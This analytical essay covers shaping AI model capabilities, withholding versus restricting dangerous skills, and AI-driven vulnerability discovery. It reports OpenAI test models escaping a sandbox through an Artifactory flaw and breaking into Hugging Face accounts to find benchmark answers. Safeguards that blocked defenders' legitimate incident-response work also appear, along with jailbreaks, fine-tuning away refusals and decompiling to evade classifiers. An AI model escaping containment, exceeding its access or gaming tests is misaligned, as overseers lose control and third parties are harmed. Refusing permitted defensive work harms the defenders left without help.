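# Shaping AI models so that safety-relevant skills arrive before dangerous ones

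## What it means to shape a model's skills, and who has proposed it

Developers of large AI models can try to choose which skills a model will have. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) call this capability shaping and define it as "selectively reducing undesired capabilities without harming desired ones". Interest in it comes mostly from concerns about safety. Some skills, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens, make a model dangerous if misused. Others, such as checking proofs or forecasting, help people manage dangerous technology. If developers could separate the two groups, they could give models the helpful skills first.

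A model's capability profile is how strong it is at each of many skills, taken together. Two models that cost the same to train could have different profiles. One could find the faulty line in a forty-page proof but fail when a user asks it to write a working attack on a known web server flaw, while the other could write the attack easily but accept the faulty proof. Their average scores over both tasks might still be the same.

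The skill profiles of real models also differ, though less neatly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares two generations of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. Both have 32 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). On a 2025 mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, the older model scored 0.9 percent and the newer one 78.1. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9. The team had listed knowledge recall among its targets for the new models, so this part of the profile presumably changed without anyone intending it.

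### Where skills enter a model

Developers train models in stages and make different choices at each. Most companies publish little about their training, but the Olmo team released its data, code and intermediate versions, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient model to follow through the stages.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and academic papers. The developer chooses which documents to include and how often the model sees each one. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, chose a mix of about 6 trillion, and repeated the text they rated as higher quality. Developers can also filter the data at this stage, removing documents or passages on a subject before the model trains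 on them. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what remained.

The next stage, mid-training, is shorter and uses more carefully chosen data. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe its purpose as strengthening specific skills, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, while keeping the model's general competence. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the pretraining total. Developers choose which skills to strengthen quite openly at this stage. The Olmo team named the skills it wanted to raise (code, mathematics and answering general-knowledge questions),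 tested the effect of individual data sources, and then tried combinations. It also trained the models on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents to teach them to handle long inputs.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning had two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated example answers, including long chains of reasoning. In preference tuning, it saw pairs of answers and learned to favour the better one. The developer chooses which examples to show the model.

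The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The developer now chooses tasks and rewards instead of texts. In an experiment that largely isolates this choice, the Olmo team started from one pretrained model and used reinforcement learning to train separate versions on mathematics, code, following precise instructions, and a mixture. The experiment studied how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning, not safety, but a developer would need the same set-up to produce different skill profiles from one model.

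It is debatable how much the later stages of training can shape a model's skills. Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining gives a model its capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that later training only draws them out in a usable form. If they are right, a model whose developer leaves attack-writing out of reinforcement learning still has the underlying skill, and someone else may draw it out. But if some skills depend heavily on practice, leaving out that practice would make the model much less capable at them.

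Mistakes made late in training, however, are faster to correct. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days through the end of the long-document stage and about 9 days after that. A developer who regrets a choice of reinforcement-learning tasks can redo that stage in days, while changing a pretraining filter means repeating nearly the whole run.

### Withholding a skill and restricting access to it

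A developer has two ways to stop a model from helping with an attack. Withholding a capability means choosing data or training so that the model never gains the skill, or gains less of it. Access restriction leaves the skill in the model but blocks its use, through methods such as training the model to refuse, running classifiers on requests and answers, or limiting the skill to vetted users. The two look the same to a chat user, who gets no help with the attack in either case.

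The difference shows once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer loses by publishing weights. Identity checks, classifiers on the developer's servers and account closures don't apply to downloaded copies. The developer also can't see what people do with those copies or take the release back. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights.

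Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a form of access restriction that stays with the weights when they are copied, but it is easy to remove. Training on a small number of harmful examples will undo it, and an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples with the right prompt. Tse and colleagues point out that one competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else, so not every attacker needs the expertise.

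Tse and colleagues are therefore interested in what happens before the weights exist. They write that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". That is true, but a user with the right data and enough computing power can still teach the model the skill from scratch. A user can also include the missing documents with a question, and Tse and colleagues concede that filtering training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied this way. They add that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Withholding training content makes a dangerous skill harder to obtain, but how much harder still has to be measured.

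The same reasoning applies to theft. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, observe that a closed deployment keeps the weights secure and puts monitors and filters around the model. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without those monitors and filters, as anyone would from an open release. A company that never plans to publish its weights therefore still has a reason to withhold dangerous skills from its model. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse, are another reason. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that classifiers on a model's inputs will ever stop all of them.

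Access restriction lets a developer choose who can use a skill, whereas withholding the skill takes it away from everyone, including a security engineer who wants to test her own network. For example, Z.AI cited dual-use risks when it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only once its safety evaluations were complete. This gave the partners a head start, but the vetting no longer restricted anyone once Z.AI published the weights.

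### Differential technological development

The idea of managing risk through the order in which technologies arrive is older than language models. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that a ban on a commercially valuable technology will probably fail, but that people can still influence the order of development. He proposed differential technological development, which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Differential technological development*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the later version from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which focuses on "the relative speed with which different technologies are developed".

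In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) brought the principle closer to advice for funders and regulators. They recommend delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that lower it: defences, safety features, and substitutes that do the same job with less danger. Following this advice requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change when it arrives. They think both are sometimes possible, and they name AI as one of the fields where the approach may be most promising.

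The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is less sure that the category is coherent. He thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He objects more strongly that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive. A missile shield, for example, protects a country but also lets it strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, because it would help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now list it there, although he has come to think it plausible that superintelligence will be needed for defence. Anyone who wants to apply the principle to a model's separate skills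 faces the same difficulty and needs some test for deciding which skills are defensive.

### Forethought's proposal

The fullest attempt to apply the principle to AI skills is *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, written by the philosopher William MacAskill and published by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates it to 26 January 2026. It is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of Forethought papers on whether governments should jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). MacAskill says the paper is work in progress and that he does not plan to continue this line of research.

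MacAskill would regulate AI development by capability, limiting the skills that pose major risks, permitting those that are generally useful, such as cancer screening, and actively encouraging those that help society deal with the risks from the rest. Most plans for an international AI project would instead bring all frontier development, often defined as any training run above some amount of computation, inside the project and forbid it elsewhere. He objects that this would stop companies from building the most helpful systems along with the most dangerous.

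The skill he most wants to limit is AI research and development, meaning machine-learning research and engineering, and chip design. He argues that once AI can fully automate that work, each advance will speed up the next and progress will become extremely fast. Developers would pass quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that may be very hard to control. Governments would have little time to respond to many other technological changes. Whoever had a small lead could turn it into a decisive advantage over rivals.

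The international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed the computation threshold and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Forethought sketches two ways to write the rule. Under the first, companies would need permission for every run above the threshold, which they would get if the authorities trusted them, if they accepted oversight and if they agreed not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Under the second, there would be no permits, but building a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation would be illegal. MacAskill considers the permit system more restrictive and the plain prohibition riskier.

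He thinks either version could be enforced, since only a handful of companies can afford such training runs. The project could audit a model's capabilities at intervals during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. Violators would risk exposure by whistleblowers, losing the right to train further models, and even prison. Companies could still earn plenty from AI that does no AI research. He adds that the law need not define the forbidden capability exactly, just as it doesn't list every form of financial fraud.

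The part about incentives is the weakest, by the proposal's own reasoning. If automated AI research turns a small lead into a decisive one, the reward for cheating is far larger than ordinary profits. The comparison with fraud is also incomplete, because a court can order a fraudster to repay the money, but a model with the forbidden skill would still exist after the verdict, perhaps in several copies.

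On the side of encouragement, Forethought lists AI for:

- forecasting, including forecasts of what AI itself will soon be able to do;
- policy analysis and advice;
- ethical deliberation, for instance about the standing of digital minds, or to gather the preferences of far more people than is normally possible;
- finding trades and treaties that benefit all parties, whether companies or governments;
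- rapid teaching, so that officials and the public can keep up.

MacAskill calls the set "artificial wisdom". Ideally, these systems would become superhuman in their narrow domains, as chess programs are, before anyone builds more general or more dangerous ones. To bring that about, governments can give grants or subsidies, award prizes, build the systems themselves within the international project, or make advance market commitments, which are promises to pay a set amount for access to an AI with specified abilities once somebody produces it. MacAskill does not include research on making AI systems safe, which others argue for speeding up. Including it would be awkward because much of it is machine-learning research, which the international project is supposed to monopolise.

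The main reason to prefer this approach to a blanket ban is that human thinking will not speed up as AI progress does, and good advisory tools would let decision-makers keep pace for longer. Forethought also expects less resistance from industry, since companies could continue doing frontier research and profiting from it. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race, because they would share in many of the benefits and have more to lose by disrupting the arrangement. A country can even benefit from its rival having some of these skills. If the United States and an adversary can both use AI to find mutually beneficial treaties, both gain.

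MacAskill acknowledges two difficulties that may prove too great. The list of restricted skills might miss a dangerous one, and third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, which is the same problem that open-weight models pose. He still thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities for the sake of the helpful ones. A reader commenting on the piece adds that it seems hard to draw a clear line around AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research.

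The plan assumes that a developer can build a model that is excellent at forecasting or policy analysis but still poor at machine-learning engineering, even though all of these draw on reasoning and machine-learning engineering also draws on the coding skill that customers pay for. It also assumes that someone with the power to separate these skills would choose to do so. Companies choose the data, tasks and rewards, and governments could pay or compel them to choose differently.

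## Which skills reduce risk: the test case of finding software flaws

Sandbrink and colleagues want to advance three kinds of technology, which offer a starting point for deciding which skills reduce risk. A safety technology modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm. A defensive technology lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology. The third kind is a substitute for the risky technology, such as a low-emission energy source. A technology is risk-increasing if it causes slow, hidden damage or makes a catastrophe possible.

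These categories suit a product with one main use better than they suit a skill. Vulnerability discovery, which means finding a software flaw that someone could misuse, fits several of them, because the work is the same until the flaw is found and the uses differ only afterward. A programmer who finds and repairs a flaw in her own program is using the skill as a safety technology. A bank that finds a flaw in a supplier's program and cuts that program off from the internet is using it defensively. A criminal who finds the same flaw and tells nobody is increasing the risk.

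Sorting skills therefore requires more specific questions. Who gains more from the skill, attackers or defenders? How fast can each side act on it? Can anyone reverse the harm? Does the skill help build more dangerous AI, which was MacAskill's main worry about automated AI research? What happens once everybody has it? Vulnerability discovery is a good test case because AI systems already do it well, and attackers and defenders already use them.

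### How a flaw becomes a patch or an attack

SC Media describes a flaw that Anthropic's model Claude found in CGIF, a library that other programs use to process GIF images. GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which normally makes data smaller but makes a few unusual images larger. CGIF reserved memory on the assumption that compression never enlarges an image, so the data from one of these unusual images would spill into neighbouring memory. Fuzzing, the standard automated method for finding such flaws, feeds a program vast numbers of semi-random inputs and waits for a crash. According to Anthropic, traditional fuzzing could not have produced the sequence of steps needed to trigger this flaw.

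A defender who finds such a flaw confirms it, usually by building an input that crashes the program, and reports it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers trace the cause, write a fix (a patch), check that it breaks nothing else and publish a new version. Then the developers of every product that contains the library have to adopt the new version, and every user of those products has to install the update.

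An attacker confirms the flaw in the same way, then finds a way to reach it from outside, for instance through a website that converts uploaded pictures to GIFs. Next, the attacker has to turn the crash into control by arranging the spilled data so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. This step is called exploit development, and a model can be good at finding flaws but much worse at this. Finally, the attacker has to locate machines that run the faulty software and break into them.

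Once the maintainers publish a patch, anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see where the flaw was, so attackers no longer need to find it themselves. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install the patch, and an attacker needs a week to build an exploit from it. The hospital is exposed for 23 days. If AI cuts the attacker's week to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. Defenders can shorten that exposure only by installing the patch faster, not by getting better at finding flaws.

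The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, in its assessment of AI's effects up to 2027, judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest fixes. How soon these fixes are installed varies widely. A web browser updates itself in the background, while a factory controller may have to wait for the next planned shutdown, and a cheap security camera may never get an update.

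### What AI systems have found and fixed

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software (software whose code anyone can read) with no human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. Although the contest rewarded repairs, the systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found and 61% of the real ones.

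Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's security researchers, looks for flaws in real-world software. In autumn 2024 it found one in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, previously known only to attackers, in time to stop them from using it. These are excellent results for defenders, but they are individual successes that Google chose to publicise.

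Anthropic's models first became skilled at finding flaws as a by-product of the company's work on generally useful assistants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic assigned researchers to improve the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities, because it did not want defenders to depend on general progress alone. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Working with Mozilla, Anthropic used the same model to find 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser within two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. In April 2026, Mozilla said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

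Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, a form of differential technological development in which only a small group of organisations that secure critical software got access to the model. The aim was to give them "a window of time" to repair flaws before similar models reached everyone else (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

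A head start helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws they find. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities found so far. Many of the reports were recent, so the figure overstates the problem, but patching is still a bottleneck. SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that small teams or volunteers without dedicated security staff maintain many of these projects. On a product page, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic tells customers that "Findings now arrive faster than teams can fix them". Anthropic sells a tool for this problem, so it has a reason to stress it, but the NCSC has given a similar warning. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed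 for years.

### Who gains more: the attacks of autumn 2026

Defenders seemed to be ahead through the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, and that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The article is mainly about a warning from Dave Chismon, another senior technologist at the NCSC, who expected attackers to gain the advantage.

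Chismon argues that attackers get clearer feedback than defenders. An exploit either works or doesn't, and automated systems do well with a signal that clear. Defence often has no comparable signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage they wanted to prevent, while an attacker whose attempt fails can try again. A human therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

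This argument is convincing for defending running networks but less so for repairing code. A programmer can patch a copy of the software, rerun the input that used to crash it, and run the program's usual tests. The results are about as clear as the signals an attacker gets, which is partly why the AI Cyber Challenge was possible. Chismon's problem returns when somebody has to install the tested patch on a machine that a hospital or bank is using.

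Attacks rose soon afterwards. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency attributed this to attackers who took software that security teams had built to test their own defences and paired it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The combination works quickly, searches exhaustively and costs little to run, but it is also noisy, which makes it easy to detect for now.

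The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order directs it to, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Skinner adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency has published a count, so the size of the rise is hard to judge.

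Both the NCSC and the FBI single out ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's defences, whose history shows what can happen when everyone has a skill. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) says that attackers were misusing it within weeks of its release in July. The code-hosting site GitHub removed it on 8 October. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, of which 7,596, about 90 percent, first appeared after that date. Some of them belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the takedown clearly did not stop the tool from spreading.

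The NCSC wrote of these attacks that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers were finding forgotten passwords and unprotected interfaces faster than before. The FBI likewise describes tools that combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. The tools improved most at carrying out many steps of an intrusion without a person directing each one, though people still chose the targets. A developer who had withheld only the skill of finding unknown flaws in code would probably have prevented few of these attacks.

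That reassurance may not last. On 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the exercise contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Few that now take weeks to patch could soon do it in hours.

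### Reversing the harm, and giving everyone the skill

A repaired flaw stays repaired unless someone reintroduces it, and an operator can usually undo a patch that causes trouble. Successful attacks are only partly reversible. A victim can replace stolen passwords and rebuild its computers, but it can't take back data that a thief has copied, and a hospital can't undo the harm done while its systems were down. Even so, damage is easier to reverse in software than in biology, because nobody can alter an engineered virus after its release.

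The effect of giving everyone the skill depends on how thoroughly defenders search. Suppose a program has a large number of flaws and an attacker finds ten of them at random. If the maintainers have already repaired half of the flaws, the chance that they have repaired all ten is about one in a thousand. If they have repaired 99 percent, the chance is about 90 percent. A clean-up therefore does little good against a patient attacker unless it is nearly complete. Real searches aren't random, which helps defenders. People who run the same model on the same code tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who run it first can repair much of what an attacker would have found.

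On these assumptions, universal access would plausibly favour defenders eventually, because they can run the best available model on new code before releasing it, leaving little for attackers with the same model to find. Until then, however, attackers can search decades of old code, much of it in devices that nobody maintains. The finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge published their systems as open source, so both maintainers and attackers can use them for free.

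### Anthropic's line between source code and binaries

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs and that companies usually ship to customers. Finding flaws in a binary is harder than in source code, because names, comments and much of the structure are gone.

Anthropic uses this difference to decide what its models will help with. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, its published account of the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says anyone may use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities. The company blocks the same search in compiled binaries because, it says, attackers do this more than defenders. SecurityWeek adds that the safeguards also block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its security) and writing exploits. Such requests go to the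 older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic expects the new safeguards to interrupt users about 85 percent less often than those on Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model.

The best argument for the line between searching source code and searching binaries is that people who have the source code can often fix the flaws they find. A company searching its own unpublished code can patch a flaw the same day. Someone who has only the binary normally has to persuade the manufacturer to fix the flaw, while an attacker can exploit it without anyone's cooperation. The line also protects commercial software whose source code outsiders have never seen.

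The permission protects open-source software much less. Anyone can download the source code of the libraries in which Claude found those 500 flaws, and an attacker's request to search them looks the same as a volunteer's. Commercial products include open-source libraries too, so a flaw in one library can expose many products to attack. The permission starts another race between maintainers trying to patch flaws and attackers trying to exploit them, and the maintainers are no better placed than before unless they search first.

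The rule also hinders some defenders. Malicious software nearly always arrives as a binary, and so does the firmware in an old router whose manufacturer has gone out of business. A hospital that wants to check a device before buying it seldom gets the source code. An attacker might also run a binary through a decompiler, a program that reconstructs approximate source code, and submit the result. Whether that would get past Anthropic's classifiers depends on how well they detect reconstructed code, and the company has good reason not to publish the details.

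So the distinction is a rough proxy for who can repair the software. It is better than a rule that blocks all security work, and a classifier can apply it without inferring anyone's motives. It works fairly well for the first two questions (who gains, and how fast each side can act) as long as the source code is private.

### Hugging Face and the defenders' complaint

Skill at finding software flaws does little to speed up AI research, except through the coding ability that both require. But it can make an AI system harder to contain, as OpenAI found in July 2026. The company was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The models ran in a sandbox, an environment without normal internet access. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes how they reached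 the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that stores software packages. Between 9 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had entered four accounts on four services in total.

The same skill could have helped Artifactory's manufacturer find the flaw earlier, though it has since fixed it. A developer that wants secure sandboxes needs models that are good at finding flaws, but it also has to contain those models during testing, which OpenAI failed to do.

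When Hugging Face staff began investigating an intrusion by a then-unknown attacker, they wanted AI to help reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

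A later report from Hugging Face identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the models' safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one. Other defenders had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so the rate could be far higher for people like Lee.

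CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Opus 4.8, given a general description of a known flaw in a real open-source project, could reproduce the flaw nearly 80 percent of the time without safeguards and 1 percent of the time with them. These figures suggest that a blunt safeguard can greatly hinder attackers, but it would also hinder maintainers who need to reproduce a reported flaw before repairing it.

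Hugging Face stressed that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an incident. This is sensible advice for large companies, but smaller ones may not have the hardware or staff to follow it. Following it also makes defenders rely on open-weight models, whose public release gives attackers the same unrestricted help.

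Anthropic vets organisations through its Cyber Verification Program and gives those it approves Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. In August 2026, it announced that it would extend the program to Mythos-class models. It also lets customers use the results of Mythos 5 without access to the model. Its scanning product, Claude Security, uses the model to search a customer's own code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. A human must approve each patch, and the user can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source projects, on top of $4 million it had earlier donated to open-source security organisations.

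Restricting the output is a clever way to separate two uses of one skill, but the separation is incomplete because a precise description of an unpatched flaw is already valuable to an attacker. The restriction therefore depends heavily on checking that customers own the code they submit. Vetting has to happen before an emergency, so the program can't help a company in time if it hasn't applied before it discovers a break-in. The volunteers who maintain small projects are the least likely to have applied in advance.

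How much these restrictions hinder attackers depends on what else is available to them. The NCSC found that attackers were managing with cheap open models, which suggests that the safeguards on hosted models did little to hinder them in those attacks. But some were also paying illegal resellers for access to commercial models, which would make little sense if the open ones were just as good.

### Where the criteria give a verdict

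Some parts of security work, such as writing and testing patches or searching one's own code before release, do well on nearly every question. Attackers gain little from these skills, and the benefit lasts. Skill at breaking into other people's running systems does badly. It favours whoever acts first, much of the damage is permanent, and in an AI system it threatens the developer's control of that system. Defenders do need some of this skill to show that a flaw is serious or to test a network, which is a reason to give it only to vetted users.

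Whether finding vulnerabilities reduces risk depends on how quickly the software is updated. Finding more flaws in a browser that updates itself within days is almost certainly good for security. For medical devices that go years without an update, publishing a fix may mostly help attackers, and someone who finds a flaw might do better to help hospitals take the devices off the internet first. A model developer can't make this distinction when choosing training data, because the same skill finds flaws in both.

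The criteria also include no rule for weighing one answer against another. Finding flaws probably makes software safer in the long run but more dangerous during the transition, and people who accept both claims can still disagree about whether to speed up discovery. Sandbrink and colleagues offer their approach as a way to generate options that then need wider assessment, and they don't claim to resolve such conflicts.

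If the time between a fix's release and its installation decides whether attackers or defenders win, the most useful skill to develop early may be testing a patch against a hospital's actual systems and installing it without breaking them. This skill gets less attention than finding flaws. Chismon says that making such autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and the NCSC is preparing a research agenda on it.

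## Do all skills rise together? Evidence from benchmark scores

A developer who wants a model to be good at testing patches but bad at breaking into networks has to train the first skill without also training the second. One easy way to judge how likely this is to work is to compare the scores of many existing models on the same benchmarks (standard tests). If the models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others, then either skills are hard to separate or developers have rarely tried to separate them.

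### How to extract a general factor

Researchers can test whether skills rise together by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores have a perfect increasing linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. In human intelligence tests, the correlations are nearly all positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

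The simplest explanation for such a pattern is the one-factor model:

score on test j = (loading of test j × general ability) + part specific to test j

General ability is a single number for each AI model, again with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on general ability. The specific part is everything else, including luck and any extra training on that subject. If the specific parts of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Factor analysis finds the loadings whose products best match the correlations in the table. Principal component analysis, a similar method, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If one such sum accounts for most of the variation, the table has a strong general factor.

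Suppose that checking proofs and writing exploits each have a loading of 0.9. The two skills then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A model that is two standard deviations above average at checking proofs should be about 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 standard deviations above average at writing exploits. Individual models will vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81²), or about 0.59. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about three in a thousand of these models will be below average at writing exploits. With loadings of 0.6, the correlation drops to 0.36 and more than one in five will be below average. The size of the loadings therefore matters a great deal to anyone hoping to find or build a model that is good at one skill but not the other.

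### How strong the general factor is

Burnell and colleagues were the first to try this on language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), they analysed the scores of 29 models on the HELM benchmarks and found three factors rather than one, which they named language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. The labels are loose, as the comprehension factor also covered recall of facts, common sense and even some deductive reasoning, according to a review of this work in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

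Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used tests from a public leaderboard and found a general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with a typical 40 to 50 percent in human samples. They also found a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge. They warned that their tests were rather similar, which probably inflated the 66 percent, and for that reason declined to call the general factor "artificial general intelligence".

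*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) found a similar pattern in a larger range of models. A few dimensions were enough to describe the performance of about 100 public models, and families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into ability. Results on simpler tests also predicted how well GPT-4 and similar models would do as agents on tasks with several steps, though the tests included no such tasks. This suggests that keeping autonomy low while everything else improves would be hard.

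The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors to the choice of models and tests. This is a general problem with factor analysis. If all the tests in a table are exams in academic subjects, a single factor will explain nearly all the variation in scores, and adding a few video games will reduce the share it explains.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the strongest general factor so far. All 28 correlations among its eight benchmarks were positive, and they averaged 0.82. In a core set of five benchmarks and 19 models, one factor explained 90 percent of the variance. It depended most on tests of difficult, knowledge-heavy reasoning, such as graduate-level science questions, and less than half as much on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

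The same study then removed the general factor's effect from the scores. Models that did better than the general factor predicted on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, tended to do worse than predicted on the graduate science questions, with a correlation of −0.80. Some negative correlation is unavoidable with so few tests, because the differences between actual and predicted scores have to cancel out, but for five equally weighted tests it would average only about −0.25. The scores therefore seem to have some structure beyond the general factor, although 19 models are too few to say much about it.

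Progress over time may also inflate the correlations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a table that covers many years will show a strong general factor even if models from any single year are quite varied. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* subtracted the steady improvement over time to check for this, and the correlations all stayed positive. However, this check does not remove the effect of budget differences between companies that release models in the same month.

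### Epoch's index and the second dimension

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known measure of general ability in language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives each model a single capability score, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores climb as models become more capable. Epoch AI estimates these together, using models that were tested on more than one benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test, and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (Epoch AI, *FAQ*). By June 2026 Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at about 162.

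A single score summarizes a model's skills well because models rank similarly on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If skills developed separately, this gap should be much larger.

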